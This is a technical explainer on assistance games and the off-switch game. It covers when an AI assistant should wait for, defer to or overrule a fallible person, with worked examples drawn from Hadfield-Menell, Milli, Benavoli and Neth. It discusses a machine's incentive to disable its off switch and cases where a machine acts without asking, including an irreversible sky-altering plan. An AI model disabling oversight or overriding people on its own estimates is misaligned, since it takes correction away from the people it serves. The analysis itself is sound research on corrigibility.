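# When an AI assistant that corrects a person's mistakes does better than the person alone

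## The decision, the baseline and the cost of attention

In AI research and decision theory, an assistant is a machine designed to get a person what they want when it has only uncertain information about what that is. Papers often call it a "robot", though it may be software with no body. Examples include a car that brakes for its driver and an agent that books travel from a one-line request. People make mistakes, and every decision takes some of their attention, so an assistant can help by catching mistakes or by sparing the person the decision altogether. It can also do harm by overruling a choice that was right or by acting on a wrong guess. The natural baseline for judging whether it helps on balance is the human alone, meaning the same person making the same decisions with no assistant and giving each one the full attention it requires.

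Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 that software should weigh expected value when it chooses between acting and engaging its user. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) cite him in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* and return to the problem because one person now often oversees several agents at once, any of which may need an answer.

### A goal that both share and one knows

Most of the theory uses a model called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a single payoff, which is how well things go for the person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who co-wrote several of the founding papers, explained on the podcast AXRP that the person knows the goal and the machine has to learn about it by interacting with the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) includes this difference in its definitions by allowing the person's behaviour, but not the machine's, to depend on the hidden parameters of the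 goal, because the machine cannot observe them.

If the machine and the person share a payoff, the machine has no interests of its own, but it can still be unsure what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the person cannot correctly write down their utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for them, so the machine always starts with some doubt. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) adds that the person may choose badly even when they know what they want. The person then has better information, but the machine may choose more reliably.

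The assumption that the person knows the goal from the start is a strong one. Hadfield-Menell acknowledges this on AXRP, giving the example of someone who has never tasted tea or coffee and has to try both before their choices reveal a preference.

### One decision, and what counts as a mistake

Suppose a machine can cancel a subscription for someone. Cancelling is worth +10 to the person if they no longer use it and −10 if they still rely on it. Doing nothing is worth 0. The only information the machine has is that the first case has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4. The person can tell which case holds after some thought, but still chooses wrongly 10% of the time, for example by misreading the notice or clicking the wrong button.

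A mistake is a choice that is worse, by the person's own preferences, than another choice that was available. Two mistakes are possible here: allowing a cancellation worth −10 and blocking one worth +10. Each leaves the person 10 worse off than the right choice would have. A choice that serves what the person cares about is not a mistake, even if it goes against the advice of a doctor, an employer or the machine. A bad result does not prove that the choice was a mistake, because a good choice can still turn out badly.

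### The noisily rational human

A flat 10% error rate, the same for every question, is one way to model a fallible person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists it as an alternative to a more common model, in which people err more often when less is at stake. Researchers call the person in that model noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. With U(a) for the worth of option a to the person, the model is one line:

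P(person chooses a) is proportional to exp(U(a)/β)

When a person chooses between an action worth U and doing nothing, the probability of choosing the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures noise. As β falls to 0, the person always picks the better option, and as β grows without limit, the choice becomes a coin flip. A β of about 4.55 reproduces the 10% error rate of the subscription example, where the right choice is always 10 better than the wrong one. With the same β, the person would err about 45% of the time when the options differ by 1, and about 1% of the time when they differ by 20. The flat error rate and the noisy model therefore agree on this example but differ when the stakes vary.

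Papers differ in how they use β, so readers who consult them should check which form each one uses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Milli and colleagues divide by it, as above. Many others multiply by it, so that 0 means random choice and infinity means perfect choice. Hadfield-Menell has done both, as his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), introduces the multiplying form. Confusing the two can reverse the meaning of a finding. For example, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β does particular harm when a machine infers what a person wants. That paper multiplies by β, so the harm comes from assuming people are more rational than they are, but a reader who assumed it divides by β would conclude the opposite. In the rest of this report, β stands for noise.

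There are two main arguments for the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the patterns of choice that reach a given average reward, this one is the most random, so it makes the fewest further assumptions about the person. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes its derivation from work by Ortega and Braun, which starts with someone who is indifferent among the options and has limited energy for finding out which are good. Choosing by the formula is the best such a person can do. In this second derivation, more effort leads to fewer errors, so the subscription example simplifies by holding both the error rate and the effort of deciding fixed.

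Using this model doesn't require believing that people literally choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, including ones in which people maximise a randomly disturbed version of their utility. It also makes the deeper objection that human motivation does not reduce to a utility function at all. Some alternatives are worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) criticises an earlier game that models a non-rational person as someone who minimises their own utility, which very few people do. The noisy model remains the standard one, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps it but lets β vary from case to case with how reliable the person's judgement is likely to be.

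### What deciding costs

The cost of deciding, c, is whatever the person gives up by attending to the decision, measured in the same units as the outcome. If the person spends five minutes thinking about the subscription and would give up 1 unit of outcome to have those minutes back, c is 1.

The early models leave this cost out. In *The Off-Switch Game* the person can review the machine's proposal at no cost, and in *Should Robots be Obedient?* giving an order has no cost either. A newer paper, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), includes it. The paper defines the shared payoff as the value of the result minus the user's costs, which include reading questions and writing answers. In its question-answering experiments, users set a budget of words per message. Messages within the budget carry no penalty, and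 a message twice as long as the budget lowers the payoff by 1, when a perfect answer scores about 1.

Wang and colleagues divide the cost further. They count the cost of notifying the person separately from the cost of the person's time in answering, so a question that the agent withdraws before the person gets to it incurs only the first. They also add a delay cost for every period in which a task stays unfinished. When several agents share one person, a question from one agent can also hold up the others, and Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of questions computed agent by agent is optimal. The cost of a minute's attention therefore depends on what else is waiting for it, and a single number c is at best a summary.

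Some of the burden on a person is harder to measure in time. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that working out what one wants takes time and can also be psychologically taxing, so even an ideal assistant would not learn everything about a person's goals. He also gave an example of scarce attention leading to error. If a self-driving car suddenly asks a passenger for a decision, the passenger has to switch context and work out what is happening on the road, and may well choose worse than the car's own best guess.

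### Four ways to divide the work

Deciding alone lowers the person's payoff by c. Someone who never erred would let the cancellation through in the good case and block it in the bad one, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − c = 6 − c. The person in the example errs one time in ten. In the good case they cancel 90% of the time, which contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4. In the bad case they cancel by mistake 10% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.1 × (−10) = −0.4. These add up to 5, so the person's average payoff is 5 − c, which is 1 unit lower than it would be without mistakes.

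Milli and colleagues instead compare their machine with one that carries out every order, which is equivalent to the human alone in the quality of its decisions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use a much higher standard, the best pair of strategies that the person and machine could have followed, judged in hindsight. Over many rounds, their algorithms approach a guaranteed share of about 63% of that optimum, and they prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. A machine can fall far short of this standard and still leave the person better off than they would be alone.

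In another arrangement, the machine proposes an action and the person may stop it. The off-switch game works this way, but also lets the machine act at once or switch itself off. We still subtract c, because the person has to judge the proposal, and may have to subtract more for the interruption. If judging a proposal takes as much work as deciding from scratch, and the person errs just as often, the example again gives 5 − c. Checking may be easier than choosing, and then we subtract less.

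Alternatively, the person decides and the machine may correct the decision. In an everyday example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a half-awake person picks a drink from a menu every morning, and a coffee-making robot that has watched many such mornings may prepare a different one. The person incurs c in full before the machine acts, exactly as they would alone, and the corrections then add to the 5 − c or subtract from it.

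Finally, the machine may act without asking. This takes none of the person's attention, so c is not subtracted, and the expected value in the example is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. That exceeds 5 − c only if c is greater than 3. The calculation leaves out the machine's running costs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise treat computation as minor compared with the user's time, whereas Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty for each search an agent makes.

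Real systems mix these arrangements. An assistant may act first and let the user correct it afterwards, so the user spends attention inspecting a result instead of answering a question. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed such corrections in their system, asking beforehand often brought no benefit.

### Free information never lowers the value of a decision

Several arguments about assistants rest on an old theorem of decision theory. In plain words: if a piece of information costs nothing, and you are free to use it or ignore it, then looking at it before you choose cannot lower the value you should expect from the choice. Whatever you would have done without looking, you can still do. With a for the available actions, the theorem reads:

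average over answers of [max over a of E(U(a) | answer)] ≥ max over a of E(U(a))

The left side is the value of learning the answer and then picking the best action for it. The right side is the value of picking one action for all answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a short proof that the left side is at least as large. Your present belief is the average of the beliefs you might hold after the answer, so any fixed action is worth the same on average whether or not you learn it. Choosing the best action for each answer is worth at least as much, and it is worth more when different answers favour different actions.

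In the subscription example, a machine with no information does best to cancel, for an expected payoff of 2. If it could learn for free whether cancelling is good, its expected payoff would be 6, so perfect information is worth 4. The person's verdict is right nine times in ten. A "yes" raises the probability that cancelling is good from 0.6 to about 0.93, and a "no" lowers it to about 0.14. The machine does best to follow the verdict in both cases, for an expected payoff of 5, so the verdict is worth 3 before subtracting the cost of giving it.

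The theorem depends on three conditions. First, the information must be free, so the theorem alone cannot settle any case in which c is above zero. Second, the decision-maker must revise its beliefs correctly, knowing how likely each answer is in each case. A machine that badly overrates the person's accuracy may do worse by asking than by not asking. Third, asking must not change the available actions or their value. Even when these conditions are met, the guarantee holds only on average. In 4% of cases the person wrongly says yes, and a machine that follows that answer cancels a subscription the person needs.

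The theorem's guarantee also depends on the machine being free to choose its own action after receiving the person's verdict, and for assistants this may be the most important condition. A machine that must obey the verdict has no such guarantee. Suppose the person answered by tossing a coin. A machine free to ignore the coin would still get 2, while one bound by it would get 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that if the person's response is unrelated to the action's value, waiting for it never beats choosing the better of acting and switching off. If the person never errs, the distinction disappears, because a machine that trusted the verdict would follow it anyway.

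## Why an unsure machine waits for a person who chooses well

For now, we ignore the burden on the person's attention by setting c to 0. Whether the machine should wait for a verdict it must follow then depends on how unsure it is and how well the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to weigh these two factors against each other.

They worried that a machine would disable its own off switch. A machine with a fixed goal cannot achieve that goal once someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to keep people from using the switch, even if nobody built in a wish to survive. They asked whether making the machine unsure about its goal would remove that reason. The game also describes any other situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch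 Game*.

### Moves, payoffs and the incentive to wait

The machine is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. Doing nothing is worth 0. The person knows U (a later section drops this assumption), while the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine moves first. It can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

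Write π(U) for the probability that the person lets through an action worth U. Waiting is then worth π(U)U on average, and the best the machine can do without asking is the larger of E[U] and 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

The same quantity can be written as the smaller of two comparisons:

Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)]}

The left-hand term compares waiting with acting at once. These options differ only when the person stops the action, which spares them a loss if U is negative and makes them miss a gain if U is positive. The right-hand term compares waiting with switching off, which differ only when the person lets the action through. Waiting is best as long as neither term is negative.

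### A person who never errs

Suppose the person is rational, meaning they let the action through if U is at least 0 and stop it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that waiting for this person is never worse than the machine's other options. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

With a rational person, 1 − π(U) is 0 for every good action and 1 for every bad one. The left-hand term is therefore an average in which good actions count as 0 and bad ones count as −U, which is positive. In the right-hand term, π(U) makes bad actions count as 0 and good ones count as U. Both terms are at least 0, so Δ is too. If good and bad actions both have some probability, both terms are above 0, and so is Δ. In the subscription example, a person who never erred would make the left-hand term 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the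 right-hand term 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Δ would be 4.

The machine gains less by waiting as it becomes surer of what the person wants, but if the person is rational, the expected gain is never negative. A machine that is 99% sure the person wants to cancel still gains 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average by waiting.

Whatever the value of U, waiting for this person yields the larger of U and 0, and neither acting nor switching off can beat that. This is true for each value of U separately, so no averaging is necessary. Waiting is therefore best even if the machine's probabilities are inaccurate or it does not maximise expected value, as long as it is right that the person never errs.

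The machine's uncertainty starts to matter once the person may err. If the machine is certain that the action is worth U, then Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) when U is positive and Δ = Uπ(U) when U is negative. (The published paper swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can exceed 0, so a machine that is certain of the value gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance that the person chooses wrongly (Corollary 1). If it is certain that cancelling is worth +10 and the person errs 10% of the time, waiting lowers the expected value by 1. The calculation uses only the machine's beliefs, so a machine that is certain but mistaken will reach the same conclusion.

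### A person who sometimes errs

For the general case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Their Theorem 2 is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the person is to let the action through when it is worth slightly more. A correction overrides what the machine would have done without asking. If μ is positive, the machine would have acted, so the person corrects it by stopping it. If μ is negative, the person corrects it by telling it to go ahead.

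To derive the formula, start with the value of waiting, E[π(U)U]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so this is μE[π(U)] + Cov(U, π(U)). Now subtract the value of not asking, which is μ or 0, whichever is larger. If μ is positive, the terms in μ leave −μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the person stops the action. If μ is negative, they leave μE[π(U)], which is −|μ| times the probability that the person lets it through. Either way:

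Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ| × P(correction)

For a normal belief, integration by parts turns the covariance into σ² × E[π′(U)], which gives the theorem. Only this last step requires a normal belief, so the covariance version holds for any belief. In the subscription example with a 10% error rate, μ is 2, the person stops the cancellation 42% of the time, and the covariance is 3.84. That gives Δ = 3.84 − 2 × 0.42 = 3, the same value as before.

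The correction term is the loss the machine would expect if the person overrode it at random. The covariance is the gain it expects because the person's overrides depend on the action's value. This gain is large when the person's approval closely tracks that value, or when the machine is very uncertain about it (a large σ²). If the person were on average more likely to approve worse actions, waiting could never help. If μ is 0, the machine has no preferred choice for the person to overrule, so the correction term vanishes and waiting is best with any noisily rational person, however noisy.

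For a noisily rational person, the slope is π(U)(1 − π(U))/β. It is small if β is large, since the person's choices then depend little on U. It is also small if the person would almost certainly give the same answer for every value of U the machine considers possible. In that case, the machine can predict the answer and learns little from it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the case where waiting for the person loses value with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should clearly drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose driving on is worth 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the toddler has a β of 100, so that the choice is close to a coin flip. The gain from the toddler's responsiveness is then about 0.0025 and the correction term about 4.75, so the car would lose nearly half the value of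 the trip by offering the switch. With an adult whose β is 1, it would lose less than a thousandth of a unit.

More doubt makes a machine defer more, but doubting more than the evidence warrants can make its results worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who adds such doubt to a machine built for an unknown customer. The designer knows how values vary across customers, and the machine receives a noisy reading of what this customer wants. The average payoff was highest when the machine was exactly as unsure as correct updating on that reading would make it. More uncertainty than that strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the payoff, and the loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose among. One explanation is that a veto can stop a poor proposal but cannot replace it with a good one, so a machine that discounts its own evidence about what to propose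 will do badly even with an excellent judge.

### How many mistakes are too many

In the subscription example, suppose the person errs with probability e, whether cancelling is good or bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, and acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is better if e is below 40%. The threshold is 40% because the machine's own best guess, which is to cancel, is wrong 40% of the time. Both mistakes are equally bad, so the machine should wait for anyone who is wrong less often than its guess. A machine that was 95% sure would wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

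When the two mistakes have different costs, and acting is the machine's best guess, the condition becomes:

e < harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm is the probability that the action is bad times the average loss if it is. Benefit is the probability that it is good times the average gain if it is. The limit on the person's error rate therefore depends on the stakes as well as the machine's confidence. Suppose a machine assigns a 99% probability to an action gaining 10 and a 1% probability to it losing 10. The machine should wait only for a person who errs less than 1% of the time. If the possible loss is 900 instead, the limit rises to about 48%.

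People rarely err equally in both directions. Someone in a hurry may approve everything, while someone wary of machines may refuse too much. Wängberg and colleagues let the error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad, and they drop the assumption of a normal belief. Waiting beats acting at once when:

P(bad) × P(person stops it, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(person stops it, if good) × average gain

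The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit the person blocks by mistake. Waiting must also beat switching off, so the good actions the person lets through must outweigh the bad ones. The decision depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain, the average loss, and the person's accuracy in each of the two cases.

The kind of error a person makes can matter more than how often they make it. Suppose a wrong cancellation has a payoff of −60 instead of −10, because the person would lose a plan that is no longer on sale. Without asking, the machine does best to leave the subscription alone, for a payoff of 0. If the person errs in 10% of all cases, always by refusing a good cancellation, waiting is worth 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5. If they err equally often but always by approving a bad one, waiting is worth 6 − 0.1 × 60 = 0, which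 is no better than not asking.

Wängberg and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they present it as covering arbitrary patterns of error, because their five numbers don't include whether the person errs on large matters or small ones. Suppose good cancellations are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the person wrongly refuses 20% of the small ones and none of the large ones. The average gain is 10 and the error rate is 10%, so the formula gives a loss of 1 per good case. The true loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. Noisily rational people also err more often when less is at stake, so the formula undervalues waiting for them. Weighting each error by the value lost fixes this, and the original expression for Δ already does so for any belief and any π.

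A less serious objection concerns how the person is modelled. To fit the game into standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. Benavoli and colleagues criticise this model, in which the person sometimes minimises their own utility, as unrealistic. But when there are only two options, picking the worse one is the same as minimising one's own utility, so the condition is unchanged even if the model is unrealistic.

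### A machine that has to learn what the person values

So far, the machine has started with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the machine forms that belief. The person first sends a message made up of comparisons between options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The machine uses these comparisons to estimate the person's utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives how uncertain each estimate is. It then compares a new option with the one the person uses now, and can adopt the new one, keep the old one, or let the person choose.

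The person in this game is boundedly rational, which here means that random noise affects how good each option seems to them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine with some doubt should always defer to a person without such noise, and that a machine with no doubt should never defer to a person with it. When the machine has doubts and the person is noisy, the answer depends on the amounts. Let U be how much better the new option is than the old one, μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the machine's estimate of U, and τ the standard deviation of the noise in the person's comparison. Their formula then reduces to:

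Δ = (σ²/s) × φ(μ/s) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/s), where s = √(σ² + τ²)

φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. These are the two terms of Theorem 2 in a form that anyone can compute. With μ = 2 and σ = 10, the incentive to wait is about 3.1 for a person with no noise and 1.9 for a person with τ = 10. It falls below 0 only when τ passes about 40. A person whose judgement is several times noisier than the machine's own estimate can still be worth waiting for, provided that the machine is close to indifferent between acting and not acting.

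Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and a message of 30 noisy comparisons. They tried four ways of estimating the utilities. Three represented uncertainty and led to similar decisions. The fourth kept only the best estimate, and the machine that used it never deferred. Corollary 1 already implies this result, because a machine that treats its estimate as exact is the certain machine it describes, so the simulation illustrates the proof more than it tests it. Still, an assistant that has to decide when to ask should not rely on a model that gives only point predictions, as an ordinary neural network does.

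In their longer paper, Benavoli and colleagues also let the machine choose what to propose. It could propose the option with the largest expected improvement, one whose advantage the person will be able to recognise despite the noise, or the one the person is most likely to approve. They call the last rule "corporate" because over repeated rounds it produces many messages, and a company that charges by use would profit from them.

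### Options the person cannot compare

A person asked to choose between two options may be unable to answer, either because they can't tell the options apart or because they see that each is better in a different way. Benavoli and colleagues treat these as separate problems.

The person can say that two options are too close to tell apart whenever the difference in their worth is below some limit. Asking then has a pair of possible payoffs, one for each option, less a small penalty for the indecision. A cautious machine defers only if the worse payoff is at least as good as what it could get without asking, while a more permissive one uses the better payoff for this comparison. The main conclusions hold under both rules. A machine with doubts always defers to a person who can tell every difference, and a machine defers to anyone else only if it has doubts. The result changes slightly only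 for a machine that knows U exactly. It has a reason to avoid asking when the options are within the limit, but not when they are further apart, because the person then makes no mistakes.

Competing values can also make a person's sound choices look like mistakes. Suppose someone must choose between two phone plans, where plan A is better by 6 on price and worse by 4 on privacy. They have to weigh price against privacy, and the weights may vary from day to day. If the weight on price averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest goes on privacy, they pick A about 84% of the time and B otherwise, although their values have not changed and neither choice is an error. If A were better on both counts, they would pick it every time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such forced choices make a fully rational person look boundedly rational to the machine, and that the choices look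 noisiest where the trade-offs are sharpest. A machine that also had no uncertainty would then never defer to the person.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person answer that the options are incomparable. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other option is better on every value the person holds. This guarantee is weaker than Theorem 1 because it leaves the machine undecided in exactly the cases that involve a trade-off. The change would still affect how developers train language models on human preferences. They usually ask annotators to pick one of two answers, with no way to decline, and Benavoli and colleagues regard that procedure as flawed from the start.

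### Is deference guaranteed?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that these results guarantee less than they appear to. Part of the argument is that the off-switch game resembles the theorem on free information, which assumes a machine that updates correctly and maximises expected utility. Some other decision rules give extra weight to the worst case, and arguably describe many people better. A machine that followed such a rule might refuse free information because it might be misleading. A machine that uses sets of probabilities, because it lacks the evidence for precise ones, might refuse it too. Correct updating is also a strong assumption, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth adds that approximating it is not enough, because any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

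Theorem 1 still holds in the case it covers, despite these objections. If the person never errs and their verdict settles the matter, waiting yields the larger of U and 0, whatever U is. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case then has as much reason to wait as any other. Faulty updating can't do any harm either, because the machine has nothing left to decide once the person has answered. Neth acknowledges in a note that it matters whether the verdict takes effect automatically. The objections are stronger when the person may err, or when the machine makes its own decision after receiving the answer.

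Benavoli and colleagues respond to several objections of this kind. In their simulations, approximate updating led to much the same decisions as more exact methods, and they argue that ordinary Bayesian learning can handle incomplete preferences. They concede that how a machine should keep revising its beliefs over time is an open question. Their replies make it plausible that a well-built machine will usually defer when it should, but they don't show that it always will, so Neth's argument against a guarantee still holds.

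The more damaging part of Neth's argument is that a person's answer can be misleading. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, in which an AI assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob waits for her answer and she never errs, she accepts only when the value is positive, which has a 90% chance and averages 45. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a unit more than booking without asking. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob does better to book without asking once ε passes about 1.2%.

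The limit on errors given earlier yields the same figure, with a harm of 0.5 and a benefit of 40.5. For a less confident Rob, who puts the hotel between −40 and 60, the limit is about 31%. So the example does not contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose Theorem 2 already allows for a machine that should not wait. Neth adds a point about the purpose of the game. The game was appealing because designers cannot write down the right goal, and a machine's doubt would protect people from that error. But once answers can mislead, whether the machine waits depends on its prior, the belief it holds before the person answers, and the right prior is presumably as hard to write down as the right goal.

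A wrong prior can be expensive even when the machine reasons correctly from it. Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time and Rob believes that the range is −10 to 90, when in truth it is −40 to 60. By Rob's reckoning, not asking saves 0.32. In reality, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking would have been worth about 17.5. Rob gives up 7.5 units to save a third of one. (Wrong models of how the person errs raise a related problem, which comes later.)

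Neth also considers a case with higher stakes, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is fairly confident that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking. But confidence alone would not be enough, because, as the case of the 900-unit loss showed, a machine that is 99% sure should still wait for a quite unreliable person if the remaining 1% is bad enough. To go ahead without asking, the machine would have to underrate the loss as well as its probability, or think people's answers nearly worthless. The failure therefore requires more specific conditions than the hotel example suggests, but it is hardly impossible, and Neth is right that one such failure could be irreversible. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person has no reason to lie to a machine that shares their goal, but this does not help much,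 because people can mislead a machine without meaning to.

A robot with a bad prior can pursue the wrong goal even when the person never errs, if the person has no veto. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The structure should become one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, a block on the side is the only good move towards shape A, while for shape B a block on the side and a block on top are equally good. A person who wants A puts a block on the side. A robot that assumes the person is just getting on with the task gives that move a probability of 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If its prior for A was b, its new belief in A is 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, meaning the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of B, that belief is still below 1/2, so the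 robot goes on to complete B. The person can't correct it at that point by putting the block on top either, because the robot then adds the one on the side and completes B anyway.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that treats each move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so the robot infers from a block on the side that the person wants A. They prove that, in the class of tasks they study, this lets the person convey any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Other researchers have questioned how well the approach works when people don't choose their moves to be informative. An off switch requires less of both the person and the robot, since the person would only have to stop the robot before it placed the wrong block.

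## How a machine that only watches a person's choices can come to choose better

An off switch lets a person overrule the machine even when the person is wrong. To do better than the person's own judgement, the machine must be free to do something other than what the person chose, and it must have reason to think the choice was wrong. Milli and colleagues showed that the person's earlier choices alone can be enough evidence. What people want often stays the same from one decision to the next while their mistakes vary, so a long record of orders can show what they want more clearly than the latest order does.

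### Someone who is right 80% of the time

Suppose someone asks a navigation app for one of two routes to work every morning. One route is always worth 10 more to them than the other because they enjoy it more. They know which route they prefer but tap it only 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent from one morning to the next. The app starts with the 80% figure but no information about which route is better, and it never receives any data on how much the person enjoyed the drive.

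The person is wrong one time in five, so a pick of A is four times as likely if A is the better route as it is if B is. Each pick of A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4, and each pick of B divides them by 4. After one pick of A the odds are 4 to 1, and the app takes the route the person picked. After 8 picks of A and 2 of B they are 4⁸/4² = 4096 to 1. If the person now picks B, the odds fall to 1024 to 1, which still favours A, so the app takes route A. It is almost certainly right, even though its only information is the person's picks.

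A single order cannot justify a correction here, because it puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the route the person picked. If the person picks A and then B, the odds are even again and the app may as well obey. The app can first correct the person at the third order, if they pick B after picking A twice. To overrule a first order, the app would need other evidence that outweighs it. If nine in ten customers prefer route A, the odds for A start at 9 to 1 and fall only to 2.25 to 1 after a first order for B, so the app does better to take A. If the person were right 99% of the time, the other evidence would have to be stronger than 99 to 1.

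### The order-and-act model

The app sees the same two options every day, but in the model that Milli and colleagues analyse, the options change from round to round. Each option has a list of features, such as a route's length, tolls and scenery. The person's preferences are a set of weights, one per feature, and an option's value is the weighted sum of its features. The machine can therefore use orders about one set of routes to learn something about how the person values routes it has never seen.

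In each round the person, who knows the weights, orders an action. The machine sees the order and the available actions, then carries out whichever action it chooses. In the most general version, an action can change the options in later rounds. Milli and colleagues assume for their theorems that it doesn't, so the machine never has to accept a worse result now to learn something for later.

They track two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the machine carries out the order it receives. The autonomy advantage is the expected extra value from what the machine does:

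autonomy advantage = E[value of the machine's action − value of the action ordered]

If the machine always obeys, the result is the same as when the person decides alone. A positive advantage therefore means that the person does better with the machine, as long as giving an order takes no more attention than deciding alone (a later section discusses the attention that orders take). The difference is 0 whenever the machine obeys, so the advantage can be positive only if the machine sometimes disobeys.

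### Never worse on average, and eventually as good as possible

The best possible machine in this model keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it after every order and picks the action with the highest expected value. Because value is a weighted sum, this is the action that would be best if the true weights equalled their average under this distribution. Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues states that this machine's autonomy advantage is not negative in any round. This is an instance of the theorem on free information, with the order as the information and obeying as an action that is always available.

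As in that theorem, the guarantee holds only on average. At the third order in the route example, the app wrongly overrules the person in 3.2% of cases, when two slips precede a correct choice. It rightly overrules them in 12.8%, when a slip follows two correct choices. The difference of 9.6 percentage points is worth 0.96 per trip. The guarantee also assumes that the machine's prior and its model of the person's errors are right.

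The machine can add at most what the person loses through mistakes, which in the route example is 0.2 × 10 = 2 per trip. Under Theorem 2, any machine that acts on an estimate of the weights approaches this maximum if its estimate converges on the truth, because it then does what the person would have done without mistakes. Meanwhile, its obedience falls toward the share of the person's orders that are right, which is 80% for the app.

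Milli and colleagues use a stronger condition for Theorem 2 than they need. They require the probability that the estimate exactly equals the true weights to approach 1, which a machine that estimates continuous quantities from noisy orders will rarely achieve. In their simulated setting, a close estimate is enough, because slightly wrong weights change the machine's choice only when two actions are nearly tied, and choosing the worse one then loses little.

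The best machine always obeys if and only if the person is rational, meaning that every order is for the best available action (Theorem 3). Each order from such a person rules out all the weights under which some other action would have been better. The current order is best under all the remaining weights, so it is also best under their average, and the machine obeys. If the person errs, the advantage approaches a positive number (Theorem 2), so the machine must disobey at some point. That point may come late. The app, for example, obeys its first two orders even though it takes into account that the person can err.

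### Worse deciders leave more to gain, but the machine learns more slowly

The maximum advantage equals the loss from mistakes, so it is larger for people who make more of them, but their orders are also weaker evidence of which route is better. Each order from someone who picks the right route 60% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of the ordered route by only 1.5, compared with 4 for someone who is right 80% of the time. The table compares these two people, with the same gap of 10 between the routes. Because the app starts with even odds, its best policy is to take whichever route the person has ordered more often, counting the current order.

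| Orders so far | App is right (person right 80%) | Advantage per trip | App is right (person right 60%) | Advantage per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.96 | 64.8% | 0.48 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 1.80 | 73.3% | 1.33 |
| 17 | 99.7% | 1.97 | 80.1% | 2.01 |
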